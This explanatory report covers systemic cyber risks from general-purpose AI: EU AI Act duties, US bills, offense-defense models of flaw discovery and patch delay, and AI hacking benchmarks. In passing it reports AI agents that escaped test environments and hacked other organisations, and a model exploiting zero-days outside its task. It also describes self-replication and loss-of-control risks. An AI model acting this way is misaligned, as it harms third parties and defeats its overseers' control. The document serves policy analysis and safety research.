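# Systemic cyber risks from general-purpose AI: software flaws, critical infrastructure and self-replicating models

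## What lawmakers mean by systemic cyber risks from general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. A model that is good at writing and repairing software also tends to be good at finding weak points in it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists cyberattacks among the large-scale harms that such models could cause, along with interference with critical infrastructure (power, water, transport, hospitals) and models that copy themselves or train other models. Three American states have since passed laws on the most advanced models, and several bills are before Congress.

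### The list in recital 110

The Act's list is in one of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain their purpose. A recital creates no duty by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces the official wording. The recital covers offensive cyber capabilities, meaning the ways a model can enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". It also covers the effects of giving models tools, such as "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure", and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The last risk it lists is that one event sets off a chain reaction, with damage on the scale of a whole city, field of activity or community.

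The recital says only that "international approaches" have so far drawn attention to these risks. It gives no probabilities and cites no incidents, and the same sentence also lists chemical weapons, discrimination and disinformation. The recital does name factors that increase the risks: a model's capabilities and reach, its autonomy, its access to tools, how its maker releases it, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

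One item on the list covers both models that copy themselves and models that train other models, which need separate evidence. Self-copying leaves a second instance of the same model running somewhere else, while training another model produces a new, possibly more capable one and can happen entirely inside the owner's data centre.

### What "systemic" means in the Act

In finance, a systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one institution spreads to the whole system. The European Systemic Risk Board, which has issued its own warning about AI, monitors the EU financial system for such risks. The AI Act uses the term differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on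 the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be capable of spreading "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products and firms that depend on it.

The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose that in one year only the best model can break into a small company's network unaided, and two years later anyone can download a model with the same skill that is well below the frontier. Read literally, the definition no longer covers the risk from the downloadable model, even though the small company is no safer. This makes the definition awkward for cyber risks in particular, because a victim's exposure depends on what attackers' models can do, regardless of how those models rank against others.

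The Act partly makes up for this with a cruder test that uses the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in for capability, which is hard to measure in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large quantities. A chip that performed 10^15 of them every second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips working together would take just under twelve days. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* includes initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the count, and describes computation as only "one of the relevant approximations"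 for capability.

The figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider, the company that puts a model on the market, can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk. In its guidance on AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps without instructions for each, the Commission reads the Act as allowing autonomy or tool use to be decisive in that choice.

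The 10^25 threshold is also becoming outdated. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on these duties assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find better criteria. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The drafters' complaint is fair for most purposes, since a rule that covers hundreds of models no longer singles out the most advanced. For cyber risk, though, the old threshold has the advantage of keeping older but still dangerous models in scope until their providers successfully argue for their removal.

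### What providers have to do

Four duties follow from the classification, on top of those that apply to all general-purpose models. In the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
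- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The last duty is partly about theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's permission. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the things security has to cover. Some developers deliberately publish their weights as open-weight models that anyone can download.

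The Act doesn't specify how thorough an assessment has to be. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. Before releasing a model, providers who sign the code identify the risks, write scenarios for how each could come about, test the model, estimate likelihood and severity, and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. If the risk is over the limit, they add safeguards and start again. The code's appendices set fairly demanding standards for the tests. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and be at least as skilled at drawing out its abilities as the criminals in the scenario would be. For most risks, 20 working days of testing is appropriate.

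There are two weaknesses here. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, although they must set the limit in advance. It also noted that they are required to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions. Much of what providers learn about their models' hacking ability will therefore reach only the AI Office.

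Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. CSET described the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates the law. Article 55 reserves that presumption for formal European standards and lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until such standards exist. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

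### How the Code of Practice divides the list

The code condenses the risks listed in recital 110 into four that signatories must always assess. Two of them, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are not cyber risks. The recital's cyber items fall under the other two.

*Cyber offence* is the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The definition covers both making attacks easier for people who could not manage them before and making capable attackers more destructive. Its examples are automated vulnerability discovery, the generation of exploits and the scaling of attacks. Critical infrastructure is not listed as a separate risk but is included here as a target.

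*Loss of control* is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It includes self-replication and "autonomously creating or improving AI models", the code's version of training other models.

The division between cyber offence and loss of control depends on who is acting, a human attacker or a model that nobody is steering. That is sensible enough for writing scenarios, but real cases may not fit neatly into one category. An agent that breaks into a company during a test, when no human wanted it to, has used offensive cyber skills during a loss of control. If a criminal tells a model to copy itself onto stolen servers, the model is replicating with a human in charge, at least at the start.

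The code's list of risk sources draws a distinction that is more useful for judging evidence, between capabilities (what a model can do if it tries) and propensities (what it tends to do). A laboratory test in which researchers order a model to replicate measures its capability but provides almost no evidence about its propensity.

### Enforcement, and where the Act stops

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and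 was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers those events. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's *development*, and recital 115 refers to serious incidents that development causes. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model also counts as being on the market if a firm uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. The Commission's case seems easier to make for a test of a model already on sale than for a test of an unreleased one.

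*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, concluded that the Act only partly covers cyber offence and leaves attacks carried out with AI mostly to older EU laws against hacking. This is right about the attackers themselves, since personal use is largely outside the Act. But it understates the duties on providers. Recital 110 explicitly names offensive cyber capabilities, and every signatory of the code has to assess them.

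### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in autumn 2025. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California now implements it will matter well beyond the state. New York has enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has followed with its own law. All three emphasize disclosure, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

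Congress has passed nothing comparable. By mid-September 2026 eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

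- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, so that a company would need approval before it released an advanced model.
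- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, included a uniform national standard. That standard was meant to prevent what the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, called a patchwork of state rules.

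Two narrower bills relate to the self-replication risks on the list. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, presented by the office of Rep. Whitesides, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the office of Rep. Lieu, is about whether the largest developers can shut down a system that escapes human control.

The EU ranks models, whereas the July FRONTIER bill defined catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident. The threshold in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from Rep. Trahan's office, was more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is clearer than the EU's wording, but it fits some cyber harm badly. Twenty thousand break-ins that each did $50,000 in damage would total $1 billion, and lawyers could dispute whether they were a single incident. The bill's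 reporting rules were broader. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that developers would have had 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and that three of the four events that triggered a report required no harm.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a small software library, a ready-made component that programmers build into their products, might unpack compressed files but check some of them incorrectly. Someone who sends it a file that exploits this mistake can then run commands on the machine.

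On day 1 a criminal group finds the flaw. The volunteers who maintain the library do not know about it, which makes it a *zero-day*. The group cannot use the flaw yet, so it spends two weeks building an *exploit*, a method of attack that works against real machines. It then breaks into a few companies and keeps quiet.

On day 40 a security researcher finds the same mistake and tells the maintainers. They write a *patch*, a corrected version of the code, and release it on day 50 along with a *CVE*, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it is still dangerous, because anyone can now compare the old code with the new, see what the maintainers changed, and build an exploit for machines that still run the old version.

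A hospital installs the patch on day 57, a small manufacturer on day 140 and a waterworks on day 230. The waterworks waits because the library is part of its *operational technology*, the computers that control pumps and valves, and its engineers will restart those only during a planned shutdown. The *patch delay* is the time from day 40, when defenders learned of the flaw, to the day the fix is installed. It is 17 days for the hospital, 100 for the manufacturer and 190 for the waterworks.

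An AI model could be used at almost any point in this story, whether to search the library's code for the mistake, build the exploit, or write or test the patch. A model by itself only produces output. To turn it into an agent, somebody has to add a *harness*, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Two teams testing the same model can get quite different results depending on the quality of their harnesses.

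Finally, if the criminals wrap their exploit in a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that program is a *worm*. Worms have existed for decades and can be tiny. Self-replication is harder for a model, which has to get a running copy of itself, including its weights, onto another machine with enough computing power to run it, without human help.

### From one intrusion to a systemic event

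Most break-ins hurt one organisation. The Act does not explain what makes a break-in spread, but the code lists features that make a risk more systemic, including speed, cascading effects, and a few actors causing disproportionate damage. For computer networks, those features amount to three conditions, and testing a model alone cannot establish any of them.

The first is shared software. If a hundred thousand organisations have the unpacking library in their systems, a single flaw in it exposes all of them, and an attacker has to find it only once. Attacks can also spread through a shared supplier. The NotPetya malware, for example, spread in 2017 through the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program.

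There also have to be many victims at once. Suppose a tenth of those hundred thousand organisations expose the library to the internet, and half of these have installed the patch a week after its release. Five thousand are still vulnerable. A gang of ten people who each need two days per break-in can get into 35 of them in a week, which incident responders can handle. Skilled labour limits the damage in this example, and it is the factor that capable agents could change most. If agents did the same work in parallel, the limit would become the number of unpatched machines, and the victims would all call the same few repair firms in the same week.

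The last condition is that services depend on one another. Hospitals need water and electricity, waterworks need electricity and telecoms, and nearly everyone needs payments to go through. Whether an outage spreads depends on backup generators, stored supplies and staff who can run the pumps by hand, none of which can be assessed by measuring an AI model. The hospital that installed its patch on day 57 may still have to send patients elsewhere on day 200 if someone hacks the waterworks.

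## Theory: whether faster discovery of flaws favours attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders search the same code, so a tool that finds flaws faster helps both. Security researchers were arguing about which side gains more long before language models could search for flaws. Part of the argument is about how many flaws there are. Fixing ten serious flaws a year will soon leave attackers with very little if a program contains 50, but will make almost no difference if it contains 50,000.

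### Can defenders use up the flaws?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made the sceptical case in 2004. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the maintainers publish a fix, and attackers start using the flaw against machines that don't have the fix yet. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. In the worst case that person is a criminal, who uses it secretly at a cost of C_priv until a victim notices. The flaw then becomes public and the cost C_pub follows anyway. With p as the probability of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

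p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

At p = 10%, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla expected them to do less, because few attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would reveal it.

The size of the stock matters because it determines p. If the stock of flaws is nearly endless, two people will rarely find the same one. Rescorla tried to estimate the stock from the discovery dates of 1,391 flaws listed in a US government index. In the reliability model he used, people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left, so discovery slows as the stock shrinks. After x years the expected rate is N × b × e^(−bx), where N is the original number of flaws and b is a constant for how quickly searchers find them.

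He saw little sign of slowing. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no significant downward trend when he fitted lines and curves to the data. When he grouped flaws by the year they had entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data exaggerates depletion, since recent programs cannot have old flaws, but even that gave a half-life of years. (Rescorla puts it at about 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another; his fitted curve implies 2.8.)

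This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because each of the four systems had only 39 to 111 flaws, too few to rule out a gradual decline. Rescorla concluded only that he could not exclude a constant rate. He also had no measure of search effort except the number of flaws found, so the rate could have held steady because more people searched each year, even as fewer flaws remained. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment replied with data from the OpenBSD operating system that did show depletion. His later work on a larger dataset found that depletion started later and went more slowly than he had first estimated.

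Readers of a cryptography mailing list raised other objections at the time. Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla (2004) that in his experience the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open. In another exchange, Birger Toedtmann noted that the argument overlooked automated, large-scale attacks. That objection is stronger now because agents working in parallel could use a secret flaw against thousands of victims before anyone notices, which would raise C_priv. Rescorla limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw and accepted that research on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

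### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to test Simon's point and got different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, used private data on more than 200 exploits that professional researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* put the risk of such disclosure below 1% in the first 90 days, but reported that 40% of the flaws became public over the lifetime of the dataset.

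In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied public and company records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample had just 57 flaws. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

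Both studies have weaknesses. The RAND sample is small, secret and possibly unusual, and its figures are hard to reconcile. A constant risk that produced an average life of 6.9 years would expose about 13.5% of the flaws each year, more than twice the 5.7% that Ablon and Bogart report for a stockpile. They also found that roughly a quarter of exploits do not survive 18 months. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a practitioner named Brown said the average life he had seen was closer to one year. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate only if someone reported it. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out, and criminals seldom report anything. The Herr data also missed one of the best-known duplicates, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which two teams found within days of each other in 2014 after it had sat in the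 code for years. The count can also be too high, because some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

The studies also differ in what they measured. Herr and colleagues measured how often people who report flaws find the same ones, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws in a private collection also became public. Ablon and Bogart's measure is probably more useful to a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, and Herr and colleagues' measure to a company running a reward programme. Neither study covers two sides searching for flaws with the same AI model.

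Under Rescorla's inequality, if the rediscovery rate is 5.7%, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones to justify reporting a flaw. With a rate of 12.7%, the figure is about seven times. If the 40% of flaws that became public over the life of the RAND data all count as rediscoveries, it is only 1.5 times. The time window therefore matters more than the choice of study. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, slides from a joint Black Hat presentation of the two studies, also warned that the time window can significantly change the result.

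The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, by a method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 50, and 10 are the same, then the first team has found a fifth of the second team's flaws. If the teams searched independently, the first team has probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, so the total would be about 500. But searchers tend to notice the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the teams looked in different parts of the program.

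Shared tools should increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Google's Chrome team runs fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's system and an outsider found it, reasoning that criminals are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. Likewise, a company that runs an AI model over its code before release can remove many of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find. This protects it less against attackers with a better model, a better harness or more computing time.

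### What happens when both sides search harder

Rescorla's data came from people searching at the pace of the 1990s and early 2000s. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what would happen if both sides kept increasing their effort. In their model a system has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D, and a flaw that defenders have found no longer counts as a zero-day. As long as neither side has found everything, the attackers can expect to hold

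A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. Take 100 flaws and equal effort. If each side finds 10, the attackers have 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, they have 25. At 90 they are back to 9, and at 100 they have none. More searching thus helps attackers first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

While both sides have found only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of the attackers' new discoveries stay useful. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, they probably already know the next one an attacker finds. Rescorla's pessimism fits the early stage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that their model supports it when effort is low. They compare the defenders' task to guarding a border, where a wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because the enemy can go around it.

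An attacker who needs only one way in is harder to stop. If defenders have found 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds ten can expect one of them to work. Anderson, whom Rescorla cites, argued similarly that having many hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, because finding any one of them is much easier than finding them all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They reported that the basic pattern still holds when returns diminish or the discoveries are related, and that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps defenders. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because greater effort could help attackers at first while greater overlap helped defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if their tools could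 find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

The model's biggest omission here is time. In its single round, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it, but the flaw in the waterworks' pump controllers remained usable for 190 days after defenders learned of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they had not studied this in depth, and the pattern can change when there is a fixed patch delay.

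### A worked example with patch delay

The following model is an illustration with round numbers, not an estimate for any real product. Attackers find a given flaw at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year, independently of each other. Once defenders find the flaw, the fix takes *t* years to reach the affected machines.

Attackers miss their chance only if defenders find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d), and attackers then fail to find it during the delay, which has a probability of e^(−at). The share of flaws that attackers hold at some point before the fix is therefore

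P = 1 − (d / (a + d)) × e^(−at)

The average time for which they hold a flaw, counting zero for those they never find in time, is

H = 1/d + t − P/a

Here 1/d + t is the average time until the fix is in place, and P/a is the average amount of that time during which attackers do not yet know about the flaw.

| Case | a | d | t (years) | Share held before the fix | Average time held (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
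| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 22% | 0.55 |
| Both sides ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 38% | 0.12 |
| Both ten times faster, delay cut to a tenth | 1 | 4 | 0.025 | 22% | 0.055 |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 | 5% | 0.015 |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 78% | 1.97 |

The starting rate of 0.1 for attackers is at least plausible. It gives them a 9.5% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, which lies between the overall figures from the two 2017 studies, though those studies did not measure attackers alone.

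When both sides speed up tenfold, the share of flaws that attackers get hold of rises from 22% to 38%, but they keep each flaw for much less time. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year is worse off. A worm may need only a few hours, so its author cares more about the larger share. The whole increase comes from the patch delay. Attackers still find the flaw first in 20% of cases, but they now find another 18% while the fix is on its way, up from 2%.

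Further acceleration eventually makes things worse for defenders on both measures. With the delay fixed at three months, the average time attackers hold a flaw is lowest when both sides are about 16 times faster than at the start, and then begins to rise. At a hundred times the original speed, attackers hold 93% of flaws before the fix, for an average of 0.18 years. If both sides found every flaw immediately, attackers would have each one for the full three months. Measured by time held, faster searching helps defenders first and attackers later, because repair has not kept up. This is the reverse of the order Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

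Delays also differ widely between kinds of equipment. According to a later RAND report on the life spans of flaws, minor software updates come every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. If these intervals are used as rough values for t, and both sides search at the tenfold rates, attackers would hold about 24% of phone flaws and 51% of industrial system flaws before the fix. The same advance in discovery could make phones safer while leaving power plants more exposed to attack.

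### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is that attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Suppose the three-month delay consists of about 18 days in which only the maintainers know about the flaw and 73 days in which the fix is public but not yet installed. If attackers need five weeks on average to build an exploit from the fix, the share of flaws they can exploit before the fix is installed rises from 22% to 89%. Making defenders ten times faster at finding flaws then reduces that share only to 87%. This is another form of Rescorla's worry, because finding more flaws does little good if attackers can turn each fix into a working exploit before most machines have installed it.

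Publishing a flaw also gives attackers a long period in which to use it. According to Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), attackers have the most success with flaws within two years of disclosure, and less as owners update or replace their machines. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues in which break-ins were fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was public and rose sharply once a ready-made tool appeared. If AI models can write such tools from a patch in hours, that early period of few break-ins may largely disappear. Some fixes are also incomplete. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) found that further exploits succeeded against AI-written repairs.

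Many machines never get the fix, for example because the manufacturer has gone out of business or nobody remembers that the device exists. For those machines t is infinite, and attackers will eventually find every flaw. If a tenth of machines are like this, the average share in the starting case rises from 22% to 30%. Finding more flaws in these machines does almost nothing for defenders unless the owner can replace or disconnect them.

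The example also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. The number of flaws attackers hold at any moment is roughly the number added per year times the average time attackers hold each one. If a large body of software gains 1,000 flaws a year, attackers hold about 550 in the starting case. Speeding up both sides tenfold cuts this to about 120. But if programmers using AI produced so much more code that they added 5,000 flaws a year, the number would rise again to about 615. AI could instead reduce the number of flaws added if the same tools caught mistakes before release, when attackers cannot use them.

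Some flaws are easy to find, and several searchers reach them quickly, while others survive for decades. The average rediscovery rate is a poor guide to these harder cases. A model better than anything before it might suddenly make a whole group of old flaws easy to find. The first side to search with it would have a temporary advantage, which the example leaves out because it assumes steady rates.

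### Which measurements would settle it

In theory, faster discovery does not generally favour either side. In the simple model, the share of flaws that attackers can use depends only on the ratio of the defenders' discovery rate to the attackers', and on the attackers' rate multiplied by the patch delay. If AI speeds up both searches equally, the ratio stays the same, but patching must speed up by the same factor to keep the share steady.

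Both discovery rates have to be measured per existing flaw. A report that an AI model found 500 flaws does not give such a rate, because the software might contain 600 flaws or 600,000. Overlap between the flaws found by independent searchers helps to estimate the total, and it also shows how often a defender's fix removes a flaw an attacker would have found. The best test would give attackers and defenders different models and harnesses, let them search the same software, and compare what they find.

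Patch delay is the easiest of these quantities to measure, at least for organisations that keep records, and it may be the most important one for critical infrastructure. It needs to be measured machine by machine, because a pump controller can keep running the old version for six months after the vendor releases a fix.

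## Benchmarks: finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws

A cybersecurity benchmark for AI is a collection of programs with known flaws, each with a task and an automatic check. For the unpacking library, researchers would put the old version in an isolated container and ask an agent for a compressed file that crashes it. A script would then try the file on both the old and corrected versions, and the agent would pass if only the old one crashed. In a repair task, the agent would edit the code, and the script would check that the attack file no longer causes a crash and that ordinary files still unpack.

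Researchers know how many flaws a benchmark contains, so they can measure the share on which an agent succeeds. This rate must be interpreted in light of what the agent knew at the start. An agent given a description of a flaw only has to reproduce it, while one given only the source code has to find it first. The type of success also matters, since a file that crashes a program is a much weaker result than an exploit that runs an attacker's commands.

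### CyberGym and its successors

*CyberGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real open-source projects. The agent gets the code and a general description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 51% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 67%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, on 83%. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

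Scores have little room to rise further. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague. It also noted that the best models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any crash counts, and that the instructions don't make it very clear that only crashes caused by the described flaw count. A model that scores 85% may therefore have lost several points by finding the wrong bug. Companies still advertise their results. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* announced a higher score than Mythos, Gemini and GPT. Google got a competitive score from a lightweight model by letting its agent call the model up to five times for each final report, as Popa and Flynn explained in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026).

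The CyberGym team also ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on the current code of 431 projects, without giving them descriptions of any flaws. The CyberGym website lists seven confirmed zero-days found by GPT-4.1 and 22 by GPT-5, including four found by both. The fish-counting method from the previous section would put the total number of zero-days at just under 40. That is probably too low, because both models used the same harness.

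Anthropic found no public test of exploit development difficult enough for Mythos Preview, but two harder ones appeared soon afterwards. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for steps towards running arbitrary code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, ordinary programs and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). It gives credit only when the attacker's code runs, though with standard protections switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of its flaws allow such an attack, so the highest possible score is well below 100%.

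### What exposure to published flaws does to scores

A public flaw comes with an advisory, a corrected version of the code and often a file that triggers it. A later model's training data may include all of them. Suppose a model has memorized the answers for 40 flaws out of 100 and can work out half of the others. It would score 70% on this test but only 50% on new flaws. Exposure to the answers can also exaggerate progress from year to year, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the answers to the same test.

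OpenAI worried enough about this to build a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On it Astra fell from 100% to 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 78.5% to 11.5%, according to the table that Penligent, a security company, reprinted. Memory may not explain the whole drop. For the original set, researchers had picked flaws that they knew or strongly suspected would allow an attacker to run code, and the newer ones may simply be harder. Still, nobody should read the perfect score as a success rate on fresh flaws. Astra's results also come from a special access programme for security work, and the default version of the model is more restricted. (During the test it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the task.)

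Flaws that a model remembers from training are still of some use to an attacker, because operators such as water utilities run old software versions for months after a fix comes out. A benchmark score that reflects such memory is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can discover zero-days, but a much better guide to the danger for machines that are slow to install fixes.

Benchmarks can use newer flaws to avoid testing a model on flaws it was trained on, but this works only until the next model's training data includes them. Google tested its lightweight model on flaws that came from Chrome's own code checks and that Google had not yet disclosed. This rules out exposure to the flaws in training, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

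### SEC-bench Pro: long tasks in browsers and the Linux kernel

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 tasks built from flaws in V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's equivalent engine) and the Linux kernel. Each program has millions of lines of code. The V8 flaws alone had earned their original finders more than $1.5 million in rewards.

The agent is told which source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error it should cause, but not where the flaw is or how to trigger it. It has 90 minutes to write a small program that triggers the flaw, and it must reason from the code because fuzzing is forbidden. This is hard in a browser engine, which rewrites JavaScript into faster forms while running it. Many flaws appear only after a particular series of these optimisations, which the agent has to trigger indirectly.

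| Model | V8 (103 flaws) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux (137) | All (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (31%) |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (4%) |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (2%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 tasks. Of the tasks it finished, it solved 58% to 91%, depending on the program, which is better than GPT-5.5. This comparison overstates its ability, though, because agents stop early when they find the answer, so the unfinished tasks were more likely to be ones where it was stuck. Lee and colleagues used this older model because safeguards blocked newer Claude models from the tasks. Each success cost about $72 with Opus 4.6 and $19 with GPT-5.5. The open-weight models were cheap per attempt,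 but GLM-5 cost more than $450 for each V8 flaw it solved.

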